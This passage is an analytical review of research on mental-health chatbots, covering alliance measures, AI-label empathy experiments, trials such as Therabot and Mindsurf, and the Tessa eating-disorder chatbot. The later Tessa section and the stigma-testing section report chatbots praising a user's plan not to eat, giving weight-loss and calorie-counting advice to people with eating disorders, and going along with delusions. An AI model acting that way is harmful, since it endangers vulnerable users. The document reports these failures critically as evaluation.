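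The four-point gap is therefore hard to interpret. The nurses saw patients in primary care, while MIBot's users were paid participants using a website. The MIBot users also knew they were talking to a program, and experiments that label responses as human or AI suggest that this knowledge alone lowers ratings of empathy.

### Whether the questionnaires still measure the same thing

Alliance questionnaires were an inconsistent standard even before chatbots. The studies that Flückiger and colleagues pooled used 39 different measures, and even the well-established ones share less than half their variance with one another.

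When clients rate on a questionnaire whether a human therapist is genuinely concerned for their welfare, they are making a judgment that could be wrong. A chatbot's user might disagree with the same item because software has no concerns, or agree because the conversation felt caring. Two users with the same experience could therefore give opposite answers, depending on how literally they read the question. Items about goals and tasks carry over more easily, since a user can tell whether the chatbot is working on the right problem. An overall score could match that of human therapy despite a weaker bond or, if people rate the bond generously, despite weaker agreement on the work. Developers would do better to report scores for bond, goals and tasks separately.

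Bond scores may also be easy to inflate. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes an experiment in which 163 people in Italy chatted with a language model for eight minutes and felt closer to it when its background instructions told it to be warm. A developer can make that change in a minute, and it might not reduce users' depression.

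Evidence that the scores predict who gets better would make them meaningful. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 for remote therapy too, but their 23 samples included therapy by phone and video, where the client still has a therapist. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* reports a more relevant case. Patients who used an internet program alongside their usual care rated their alliance with it after three weeks, and higher ratings were associated with a larger drop in symptoms, even after the researchers controlled for early improvement. So ratings of a program can be informative about outcomes. Researchers who measured both alliance and symptoms in a chatbot trial could do the same analysis.

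### The same words under a different label

Researchers change the label on a message to separate the effect of its words from the effect of knowing who wrote them. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply written by either an AI or an untrained person. The researchers told them it came from an AI or from a person, regardless of who had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. Wakslak told USC (2024) that the two effects were similar in size and essentially canceled out. People who knew their reply came from an AI felt about as heard as people who knew theirs came from a human.

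Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ruled out differences in wording by using AI-written replies throughout and varying only the label. They ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. In one, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply supposedly written by either an AI or another participant. Those who believed a human had written it rated the reply as more empathic, with an effect size of 0.34. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated this study for a course project with a newer model and 272 people, and found an effect size of 0.47. The effect of the label doesn't seem to have shrunk as models improved.

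The AI label affects some kinds of perceived empathy more than others. In Zhao's data, it made little difference to whether people felt understood, but more to whether they felt that the responder shared their feelings and cared. Rubin and colleagues likewise found their effects mainly in replies that emphasized sharing and care. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants regarded AI empathy as a simulation, and most thought the real difference from human empathy lay in resonating and caring.

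This is fairly good news for motivational interviewing, because its main tool, the reflection, conveys understanding. Correctly restating why someone smokes loses little of its effect when a chatbot does it, though claiming to feel the client's pain probably loses more.

When given the choice, people mildly prefer empathy from humans. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had participants imagine painful situations, such as arriving to visit a father who has just died, and then pick a reply from one of two decks, accurately labeled "human" and "AI." In the first three studies, participants picked the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time.

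Yet participants rated the AI's replies higher. In the second study, where undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, the AI led by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, Wenger and colleagues used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, some of them by trained crisis responders, and the lead shrank to about 0.2. Most of the AI's advantage therefore seems to be over ordinary people doing their best, which is not the standard a counseling protocol has to meet. Participants also rated only replies from the deck they had picked, so the AI's ratings came disproportionately from people who were open to it.

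Each of these experiments involves only one written reply, usually from a stranger, so they can't show whether the discount fades over weeks of conversation or grows as the user notices that the program has no experiences of its own to share.

### Koko

In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of Koko, a peer-support service where members write encouraging messages to each other, announced on Twitter that the company had let supporters draft replies with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Supporters could edit or discard each draft before sending it. About 4,000 people received help this way. Morris wrote that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those people wrote on their own, and that response times fell by half. Koko dropped the feature anyway. Morris said it stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages, because simulated empathy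 feels "weird, empty."

Critics objected that Koko had experimented on people in distress without their informed consent. Morris answered that the feature was opt-in. He gave no figures for the change after people found out, so the episode is anecdotal evidence from someone who knew the service well.

Later experiments make the anecdote believable. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared identical medical advice under three labels. Readers found the advice less empathic when the label named an AI than when it named a human, with an effect size of 0.27. The drop was nearly as large, at 0.26, when the label named a human working with an AI. Participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues also felt less empathy from a supposedly human reply if they suspected AI help.

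Drafting aids may still improve the messages themselves. *Human 2.0?* reports a randomized trial in which AI suggestions led people to express more empathy to support-seekers, with a larger effect among those who had found empathy hard to express. But if a service's benefit depends on users not knowing about the AI, the benefit will end when they find out.

### What human contact adds to a digital program

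Label experiments measure how people feel a minute after reading a message. Trials of internet self-help programs track people for longer, and researchers can test what a human helper adds by giving two groups the same program but only one group a coach. The typical program teaches cognitive behavioral therapy in weekly lessons. In the guided version, a coach sends short messages about the user's progress and answers questions, while users of the unguided version work alone.

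Baumeister, Reichler and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of guidance on Internet-based mental health interventions*, pooled trials that directly compared guided and unguided programs. Guidance improved symptoms by a further 0.27 standard deviations and nearly tripled the odds of finishing the program. The coaches' qualifications made no detectable difference, although only four trials had tested this.

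Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, later combined individual patients' data from dozens of trials. Guided users ended treatment 0.8 points better than unguided users on a 27-point depression scale, but the study found no evidence of a difference six or twelve months later. Guidance helped more when people started with worse depression, and many with mild symptoms did about as well without it.

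A human coach therefore helps, but less than one might expect from what therapists say about relationships. The pattern also suggests that the coach helps mainly by keeping people going. Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011) argue in *Supportive Accountability* that people persist when they expect to have to explain to someone what they did or didn't do. The coach agrees on clear expectations with the user, checks whether the user has met them, and asks about it. This works only if the user sees the coach as trustworthy, well-meaning and competent, since otherwise it feels like nagging. Users who are already strongly motivated need it less.

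A chatbot can agree on homework with someone, remember it and ask a few days later how it went. But people may not feel answerable to a chatbot, because skipping the homework lets nobody down. Reminders can work without that feeling, and a language model that asks good follow-up questions may keep people engaged better than the automatic emails of older programs. A trial could test whether believing a person is involved makes a difference by sending all participants the same check-ins and telling only half of them that a coach was reading their answers.

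Existing chatbot trials may overstate how well people keep using a chatbot without human support. Unlike people who download an app at home, Therabot's users knew that researchers would assess them after four and eight weeks, and they had a study team ready to intervene if they were in danger.

### The critique that a program has nothing at stake

Some clinicians and researchers think the therapeutic relationship cannot transfer to language models at all. Moore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* that a therapeutic alliance requires human characteristics, including an identity and a stake in what happens. A therapist who harms a client may lose a license and has to live with the memory, and these stakes are part of why a client can take the therapist's concern seriously.

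Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues (2026) write in *The Digital Mirror* that good therapists sometimes respond in ways the client does not expect, rather than simply mirroring them, so that the client sees their own view as one among several. Cavalera and colleagues call these responses calibrated mismatches and think a program without a life of its own would struggle to make them feel authentic. They also note that therapy is supposed to make the therapist unnecessary, whereas a chatbot is available at all hours for as long as the user likes. The therapist with the thought diary did something of this kind when he declined to take over.

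Moore and colleagues also tested language models' behavior against guidelines that major medical institutions use for therapists. To measure stigma, they gave the models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked, for example, how willing they would be to work closely with the person. The models' answers showed more stigma toward schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward depression, and larger and newer models were no better. The researchers then sent messages that suggested delusions, suicidal thoughts or other serious symptoms, and judged whether the replies followed the guidelines, for instance by not going along with a delusion. Human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time and commercial therapy chatbots less than 60%.

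These results may not apply to current models. The tests used models from GPT-4o's generation, which several newer generations have replaced, and developers can train models to avoid known failures. The stigma test is also indirect, since a model's answer about working next to a stranger may not predict how it treats a client with schizophrenia. The argument about stakes is more durable, because newer models still have no license to lose.

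How much the missing stake matters depends on what a stake does for the client. In the label experiments, the same words comforted people less when they thought no person was behind them, by about a third to a half of a standard deviation. This is evidence against the strong form of the view, described by Wenger and colleagues, that it makes no difference whether anyone meant the words as long as people feel comforted and understood. But the loss is moderate and good wording can make up for it, which weakens the critics' case too. There is little reason to think a stake is necessary for agreement on goals and tasks. It probably matters most for persistence and in moments of danger, when the client needs someone who will act.

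### Disclosure, and people with no helper

Knowing that the helper is a machine can also be an advantage. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 US adults who had experienced or imagined a minor slight, such as a rude remark. People who got support from an AI worried less about being judged than those who got it from a human, and in the first three studies this improved their well-being. In an older experiment by Lucas and colleagues (2014), participants spoke to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running it reported less fear of disclosing personal information than those who believed a person was.

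Franker answers would help protocols that begin with a screening question about drinking or suicidal thoughts, but the evidence does not quite extend to those cases. Raveendhran and Foulk warn that they studied everyday slights and measured the effects immediately, so the results may not hold for serious problems or longer support. If people feel less judged by a chatbot because it has no social motives, they may also feel less obliged to it for the same reason, and supportive accountability depends on some sense of obligation. A chatbot might then be better at getting people to admit to a problem than at getting them to finish treatment.

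The practical reply to the critics is that many people aren't choosing between a chatbot and a therapist. Jacobson estimates that the US has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Almost 75% of the people who used Therabot in the trial were receiving no medication or other therapy. For them, the fair comparison is with a waitlist, and a chatbot with a weaker bond than a therapist could still be worth having.

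This reply would fail if chatbots kept people from seeking human care, but one small trial found the opposite. Cavalera and colleagues report that, among 60 people waiting for treatment, 93% of those who used a chatbot entered care within three months, compared with 70% of the control group. The difference comes to about seven people, and someone who talks to a general-purpose chatbot with no appointment coming up may behave differently.

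## Trials that measured symptoms

The first trial of Woebot, published in 2017, was short and relied on questionnaires, like many later chatbot trials. Woebot, a rule-based chatbot, taught cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and plan rewarding activities. Im and Woo report that 70 American college students took part for two weeks. Students who used Woebot ended up less depressed than the control group, with an effect size of 0.44, but not significantly less anxious. With about 35 students in each group, an effect of that size has a margin of error of nearly half a standard deviation either way.

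A later trial tested Woebot with 192 women who had recently given birth. Compared with usual care, Woebot improved their scores on a general depression questionnaire but not on one designed for new mothers.

### Therabot

The Therabot trial tested a generative chatbot on people with more serious problems. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had clinically significant depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, then they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

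Therabot is a long way from a protocol pasted into a model's instructions. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, puts its development at over 100,000 hours of human work, including training the model on therapy dialogues that experts had curated. The review gives these results for depression, measured with the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale that runs from 0 to 27:

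| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Clinicians often treat a five-point drop as meaningful, and the average Therabot user's score fell by more than that. But the waitlist group improved 43% as much as the Therabot group in the first four weeks and 53% as much over eight. The 51% reduction in depression that Im and Woo list for Therabot therefore includes a good deal of improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

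#### Two effect sizes for the same result

Im and Woo give the effect on depression as about 0.85, which is large by convention. The averages in the table suggest a smaller number. Individual changes in score had a standard deviation of about 6.1 points in both groups, so dividing the difference by the spread gives

3.50 / 6.08 ≈ 0.58

at four weeks, and the same calculation gives 0.62 at eight. To get 0.85, one would have to divide by about 4.1 points instead. Researchers can arrive at a smaller divisor by using the spread of scores at the start of the trial, which tends to be narrow when everyone enrolled is depressed, or by using a statistical model that removes some of the differences between people. Both are accepted methods, but 0.58 and 0.85 describe the same 3.5 points. Anyone who compares Therabot's 0.85 with another trial's effect size may mostly be comparing two ways of dividing.

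The reported effects at four weeks were almost as large for anxiety (0.84) and for concern about weight (0.82), though the effect on weight concern had fallen to 0.63 by week eight. All these figures come from questionnaires, and participants knew whether they had received the chatbot or were still waiting for it, which probably makes Therabot look somewhat more effective than it is. Dropout is less of a worry than in most app trials, since only seven people withdrew.

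#### The staff behind the chatbot

Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it sent them, and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. They made 13 such corrections and stepped in another 15 times over safety concerns. Users sent about 27,500 messages in total, or about 260 each, so staff corrected Therabot about once per 2,000 user messages.

That error rate is low, but it still meant 28 interventions among 106 users. At the same rate, a service with a million users would need more than 250,000. The trial is evidence for Therabot when used with this staff, and it did not test the chatbot without them.

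### Mindsurf

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, ran a much larger and longer trial. They randomly gave half of 1,964 Mexican women free access to Mindsurf, a commercial CBT app, and made the other half wait six months. The women had at least mild distress, no graduate education and low to middle incomes.

Women with access to the app scored 0.29 standard deviations better on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being across surveys at one, two and six months. This average includes the 13% who never downloaded the app. At follow-up, 50% of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without. The researchers had asked economists and mental health experts to predict the results, and the experts expected less than half the benefit.

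Mindsurf's gain was 1.6 points on a depression scale almost identical to Therabot's. Angelucci and colleagues call this similar to Therabot's effect, which they report as 1.5 points, but the averages from Therabot's trial imply an effect of 3.5 points. By that figure, Mindsurf's effect is about half as large, in a group that included many milder cases.

#### Benefits that outlasted use

The share of women in the treatment group who used the app fell from 82% in the first week to 36% in the eighth and about 10% by month six. The treatment group still had an advantage of 0.25 standard deviations over the control group at six months.

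The researchers also tested whether longer use helps. At three months they extended full access for a randomly chosen half of the treatment group and cut the rest back to the mood diary. The women with extended access used the app for 68 more minutes in total but did no better. The estimated difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about −0.16 to 0.10, so any benefit from the extra access was probably small.

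Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned useful habits early and kept them. Women with access to the app reported doing more breathing exercises, writing more about their feelings and keeping more regular bedtimes, and they slept about ten minutes longer a night. The researchers estimate that better sleep and healthier behavior account for 34% to 48% of the gain. This estimate is less reliable than the main result because they randomized access to the app, not the habits, and women who feel better for some other reason may also sleep better.

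Expectation may also explain part of the gain. Every week, the researchers asked the women to pick a happy, neutral or sad emoji. In the first week, women with the app were already 10 percentage points more likely to pick the happy one, which seems early for new habits to have helped. The researchers checked whether the women were giving answers to please them, for example by telling some of them the study's main hypothesis. This did not increase the effect, but the women could still have sincerely felt better because they had been offered help.

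#### How much the chatbot contributed

Mindsurf combines its chatbot with guided exercises, a mood diary and self-assessments. The women spent most of their time in the app on the chatbot and the exercises, and the trial had no group that got one without the other. The 0.29 is therefore the result for the whole app. A third group with the exercises but no chatbot would have shown what the chatbot added.

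The trial also provides better evidence on whether chatbots keep people away from human care than the small waitlist study in the previous section. About 20% of the women with access had seen a psychologist or therapist in the previous month, compared with 15% of the control group. The extra therapy explained at most 5% of the improvement in mental health.

### A therapy chatbot against plain ChatGPT

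If a chatbot outperforms a waitlist, the reason may be common factors rather than its protocol. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*.

The researchers' therapy chatbot, ChatMind, uses solution-focused brief therapy. It asks about the user's problem and expectations, then helps them find a small step that would improve the situation. The researchers recruited 185 adults and included 147 in the analysis. For three weeks, one group was supposed to have three sessions a week with ChatMind. Another was supposed to talk to ChatGPT just as often about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. A third group only filled in questionnaires.

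Depression scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than with the questionnaires, effect sizes of 0.47 and 0.44. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale that also covers depression's effect on daily life. As in the trial of Woebot with new mothers, the benefit depended on which depression scale was used.

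The two chatbots differed by only 0.19 points, in ChatMind's favor, but the trial was too small to show that the protocol adds nothing. The 95% interval runs from ChatMind being 2.59 points better to 2.20 points worse, so the protocol could roughly double the benefit of talking to ChatGPT or remove nearly all of it.

Kuta and colleagues designed the trial as a pilot. They calculated that 16 people per group would be enough to detect an effect size of 1.24, far more than psychotherapy usually achieves. They would have needed nearly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two chatbots. They also lost 37% or 52% of participants, depending on which of the paper's two counts one uses.

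Even a larger trial of the same design could not have isolated the effect of the protocol, because the two products differed in other ways. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps partly because ChatMind users had to enter a promo code first. ChatGPT may also have used therapy techniques without being told to, and the researchers did not measure fidelity in either group.

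Woebot's developers avoided this problem by comparing two versions of one product, though to study a different question. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week, double-blind trial in which 160 people used either the rule-based Woebot or a version with generative elements. The trial focused on safety and user experience.

In an older trial of 148 Chinese students, described by Im and Woo, the CBT chatbot XiaoE reduced depression more than a general-purpose chatbot or an e-book did. The general-purpose chatbot predated ChatGPT, so a current one would probably be harder to beat. Taken together, these results suggest that much of the short-term benefit comes from things any good chatbot offers, such as attention and a reason to put a problem into words, and the protocol may add a modest amount.

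### The same therapy in an app and a workbook

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomized 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to six weeks with either an app or a digital workbook. Both contained the same CBT lessons and exercises, but the app delivered them through conversation with a language model, while the workbook presented them as text, pictures and blank boxes. The team includes employees of Limbic, the company that makes the app.

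| Over six weeks | Limbic app | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Average times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Average minutes of use | 61 | 16 |
| Fall in depression score (PHQ-9) | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Fall in anxiety score (GAD-7, 0 to 21) | 2.46 | 3.13 |

People used the app almost four times as long as others used the workbook, but with no clear extra benefit. The workbook figures miss some use because 10% of that group printed it out, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The team's statistical model, which uses all the weekly scores, implies that the app was about 0.3 points better on depression after six weeks, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.9. A large advantage for the app is therefore unlikely.

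The trial had no untreated group, so it is harder to say whether either one helped. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the improvements were larger than people on waitlists typically show. But Therabot's waitlist group improved by 2.63 points in four weeks, which weakens that argument, even though Therabot's participants were probably more depressed at the start and had more room to improve. McFadyen's team first planned the study as a noninferiority trial and then analyzed it as a test of whether the app was better, but neither design makes up for the lack of an untreated group.

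#### More use without more benefit

McFadyen and colleagues found that people who spent longer with the app or the workbook improved faster. Anxiety also fell further among app users who chose more of the app's guided sessions, in which the chatbot explores a problem and then suggests an exercise. But people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep using the app or workbook, so neither finding shows that use caused the improvement.

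When researchers randomize people to conditions that increase use, the extra use tends not to improve symptoms. People used Limbic's app more than the workbook, and Mindsurf's extended access increased use further, but neither increase improved symptoms. In a trial by So (2026), people given an AI-supported version of internet CBT were more likely to take part each week than the comparison group, but their depression scores were not significantly different at week 7 or month 3.

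This result casts some doubt on the idea that human coaches improve internet programs mainly by keeping people using them, since a chatbot that did the same should then have worked too. Perhaps coaches also get people to practice skills in their daily lives, which minutes in an app don't measure. Or an hour over six weeks, though four times as long as people spent on the workbook, may still be too little to make a difference.

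Limbic's app looks better in a study of 244 patients attending group CBT in England's National Health Service. Im and Woo report that patients who used the app between sessions had a recovery rate 25 percentage points higher than those who didn't, and were less likely to drop out. The study wasn't randomized, so the app users may have been more motivated from the start. They also had a human therapist, and the app may work better as an addition to therapy than as a replacement.

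### Pooled results

Zhang pooled 14 randomized trials of generative chatbots, including those of Therabot and Limbic. The average effect on symptoms was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.59. The effect was 0.49 for depression alone and 0.43 for anxiety, but the interval for anxiety included zero.

Individual trial results varied so much that this average is a poor guide to any particular chatbot's effect. Zhang also calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall. It ran from −0.85 to 1.67, from serious harm to a benefit several times that of most therapies.

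The chatbots had little in common. Some delivered therapy, but others helped students practice spoken English or explained anesthesia to patients before surgery. Zhang's main finding about what makes chatbots effective was that socially oriented ones, built mainly for company or emotional support, worked much better than task-oriented ones. Because the task-oriented group includes the chatbots for language practice and medical information, this is poor evidence that company works better than a therapy protocol. Human assistance and the type of control group made no detectable difference, though 14 trials are too few to rule out a difference.

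Zhang judged none of the 14 trials to be at low risk of bias and rated five at high risk. Clearly positive results were about 3.5 times as likely as other results to appear among the trials, which suggests that some disappointing results went unpublished, although adjusting for this did not lower the estimated effect. Only 7 of the 44 outcomes came from trials with a later follow-up. The total of 6,314 participants presumably counts some people more than once, since all 26 studies in the wider review had only 5,469 people between them.

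Other reviews, which include older kinds of chatbots, found similar average effects on depression:

- *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* puts the effect at 0.40 across ten studies. Across eight studies of anxiety it was only 0.03, which is practically nothing.
- *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* gives 0.46 across 11 trials, with an interval that includes zero. Leaving out the 2017 Woebot trial reduced the share of variation that came from real differences between trials from 87% to 60%.
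- *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress and Promoting Health* covers adolescents and young adults and gives 0.43. Chatbots that retrieve stored replies had the most reliable effect, while the effect of generative ones was not statistically significant.

A typical mental health chatbot seems fairly likely to have a small to moderate short-term effect on depression. The evidence for an effect on anxiety is much weaker, and Therabot's large effect on anxiety is an exception.

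Hua and colleagues found that only 16% of studies of language-model chatbots tested clinical efficacy, a figure that critics of the field often repeat. It is a share of studies, not the share of chatbots in use that have passed a trial, and it predates the Mindsurf and ChatMind results.

### Who the trials leave out

These trials often exclude the people for whom a mistake would be most dangerous. McFadyen and colleagues excluded anyone who reported being at risk of harming themselves or others, drank ten or more units of alcohol a week, used recreational drugs more than weekly, or had recently changed their psychiatric medication. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition.

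Angelucci and colleagues list no exclusion for suicide risk, and they checked whether the app made some women much worse. Severe depression was 2.7 percentage points less common among women with access, a reduction of about a quarter. This is reassuring, but benefits to many women could hide harm to a few. The trial also used the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so it does not show whether those thoughts became more or less common.

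Trials of this size can't rule out rare harms. McFadyen and colleagues recorded no serious adverse events among 322 app users. By a standard rule of thumb, no events among *n* people is compatible with a true rate as high as 3/*n*, or about 1 in 107 for this trial. At that rate, more than 9,000 of every million users would have a serious adverse event. The trial had also screened out people who said they were at risk.

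Participants also tend to be people who like the idea of a chatbot. About 826,000 people saw the advertisements for the Mindsurf trial, and 1,964 took part. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, people with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to complete the final survey. About 60% of Therabot's participants had a university degree. A clinic that offered a chatbot to every patient on its waiting list should expect less use than these trials found, and probably a smaller benefit.

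### How much of a therapist's effect the chatbots keep

None of these four trials included a group that saw a human therapist, so the share of the human effect that a chatbot retains has to come from comparing different trials. For human-delivered CBT, Angelucci and colleagues cite estimates of 0.47 (adjusted for unpublished results) and 0.60 (from the trials least prone to bias) for its effect on depression. Dividing each chatbot's effect by these gives the following shares:

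| Chatbot and time point | Effect on depression | Share of 0.60 | Share of 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindsurf, 1 month | 0.31 | 52% | 66% |
| ChatMind, 3 weeks | 0.47 | 78% | 100% |
| Therabot, 4 weeks, from the averages | 0.58 | 97% | 123% |
| Therabot, as reported | 0.85 | 142% | 181% |

These results do not show that Therabot outperforms therapists. The human figures come from trials with a mix of comparison groups, some of which got ordinary care, while every chatbot in the table was compared with people who got no treatment from the study, which makes a benefit easier to show. The chatbot effects also come from the first month or so, and only Mindsurf has results at six months. The method of calculating Therabot's effect size alone changes its share by about half.

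The Limbic trial allows a stricter comparison, because its control group got the same therapy content in a workbook. The app beat the workbook by 0.3 points, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Human coaches added 0.27 standard deviations in the trials that Baumeister and colleagues pooled, so the app added about 20% as much as a human coach. The range is roughly −20% to 65%, and it would be wider if it included uncertainty in the human figure. This is a rough estimate, because the coaches worked with different programs and patients.

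Mindsurf costs institutions about one dollar per user per month, so even a modest benefit could be worth having. But these trials give someone who can choose between a chatbot and a therapist no good reason to expect the chatbot to work as well.

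## The Tessa chatbot at the eating-disorders helpline

A trial tests one version of a chatbot with one kind of user. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, did well enough in a randomized trial that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, put the chatbot on its website in February 2022. Fifteen months later NEDA took it down because it was giving users dieting advice. By then Tessa's software had changed since the trial, and NEDA was directing a different group of people to it for a different purpose.

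### From Student Bodies to Tessa

Tessa's lessons came from Student Bodies, an eight-week online course for young women whose strong worries about their weight and shape put them at risk of an eating disorder. The course used CBT, and human moderators ran a support group alongside it. *Using the Internet to Reduce Weight-Shape Concerns* (Eating Disorders Review, 2005) describes a trial with 477 women. Over a year, the average score for these worries fell from 58.0 to 49.9 with the moderated course and rose from 59.8 to 64.0 on the waitlist. Miller's *Tips from Other Journals* adds that the course reduced new eating disorders in two subgroups, heavier women and women who were already using unhealthy methods to try to compensate for eating.

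The moderators seem to have produced much of the course's benefit. *Internet-based preventive intervention for reducing eating disorder risk* (Kass, Wilfley and colleagues, 2014) compared the course with and without a guided discussion group. Adding the group improved weight and shape concerns by a further 0.52 standard deviations. But moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, MDedge reports, which made the course hard to offer widely.

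A team led by psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and psychiatrist C. Barr Taylor therefore rewrote it as Body Positive, an introduction and eight short conversations that Tessa delivered by text message. NEDA helped fund the work, and X2AI (now Cass) supplied the chatbot platform.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa, with no moderator, or to a waitlist. Tessa reduced weight and shape concerns by 0.20 standard deviations more than the waitlist after three months and by 0.19 after six. It made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety or how much the women had absorbed the ideal of being thin.

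So moderators added more than twice as much benefit to the older course as the chatbot course provided over no help. This ratio is rough because the two trials differed in participants and timing, but removing the moderators probably eliminated a good part of the program's effect.

The trial's most striking result was that women given Tessa had about twice the odds of staying free of an eating disorder for six months (2.13, with a 95% interval of 1.26 to 3.59). This needs replication, because it would be odd for a chatbot with a small effect on the main risk factor to prevent illness across the whole group when the moderated course had done so only in two subgroups. Taylor told MDedge that he was surprised by how well Tessa worked.

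### What the script could not handle

The researchers knew Tessa's weaknesses well because they had read its conversations. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes monthly reviews of transcripts that included 52,129 comments from 2,409 users.

The most common problem was that users gave answers the writers of Tessa's prewritten replies had not anticipated. Tessa asked users what made them feel good about themselves, and one wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user said their goal for healthy eating was not to eat, and Tessa told them to give themselves a pat on the back. The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording, so that Tessa would thank the user for thinking about the question. Chan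 and colleagues acknowledge that the new reply still did not address a user's plan not to eat.

Tessa also reacted to keywords regardless of context. One user wrote that they were "only hurting" themselves with negative talk about their body, which was the insight the lesson was meant to produce. The crisis module flagged this as a suicide risk and got stuck in a loop, and the user left. The team kept the module on anyway, which was reasonable because a false alarm does less harm than a missed emergency.

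When users asked their own questions, Tessa usually said that it didn't have an answer yet and went back to the script. This frustrated people, but it also kept Tessa from giving bad advice on subjects the script didn't cover.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge whether a comment was positive or negative. Chan and colleagues also call Tessa a hybrid, but the algorithm only chose among prewritten replies, and the team used it to fix the misplaced praise. The bad replies that *Ethical Challenges* cites as evidence are what one would expect from a plain script.

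Chan and colleagues recommended that reviews continue even after a program is "finalized," because any later change could introduce new problems. They also hoped to eventually use the transcripts to build an AI-driven version if the scripted one proved effective.

### The helpline closes

NEDA had run a helpline for more than 20 years. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year, and that a few paid staff and up to 165 volunteers answered them. Many of the volunteers had recovered from eating disorders themselves. Contacts more than doubled during the pandemic, and more of them came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse.

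The staff asked for more support and voted to form a union. Four days after they told NEDA the vote was certified, NEDA told them it was eliminating their jobs. Abbie Harper, one of the staff, called this "union busting, plain and simple," according to Fortune (2023). NEDA denies any connection. Its managers said that volunteers without crisis training could not safely handle crisis calls, that these calls increased its legal liability, and that people were waiting up to 11 days for a reply. These problems were real, but they don't explain why NEDA announced the cuts when it did.

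NEDA's statements also conflict on whether Tessa was a replacement. On the call announcing the layoffs, its board chair spoke of "a transition to Tessa" around June 1. After the chatbot failed, chief executive Liz Thompson said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa had been separate and that NEDA had not meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. In a statement in the Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can't Care Like We Do* (2023), the helpline workers replied that NEDA had replaced them with a chatbot, whatever it called the change, and the board chair's words support them.

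### Who knew about the generative feature

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa over the Memorial Day weekend of 2023. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, Tessa described its role as supporting "individuals who are struggling with eating disorders," a group the trial had excluded. It then gave her weight-loss targets and advised her to count calories and weigh herself daily. Fortune (2023) reports Maxwell as saying that NEDA first called her account a lie on social media, then deleted the post once she sent screenshots. The psychologist Alexis Conason then got similar advice, and NEDA took Tessa down on May 30.

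The parties disagree about how this became possible. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest set of accounts:

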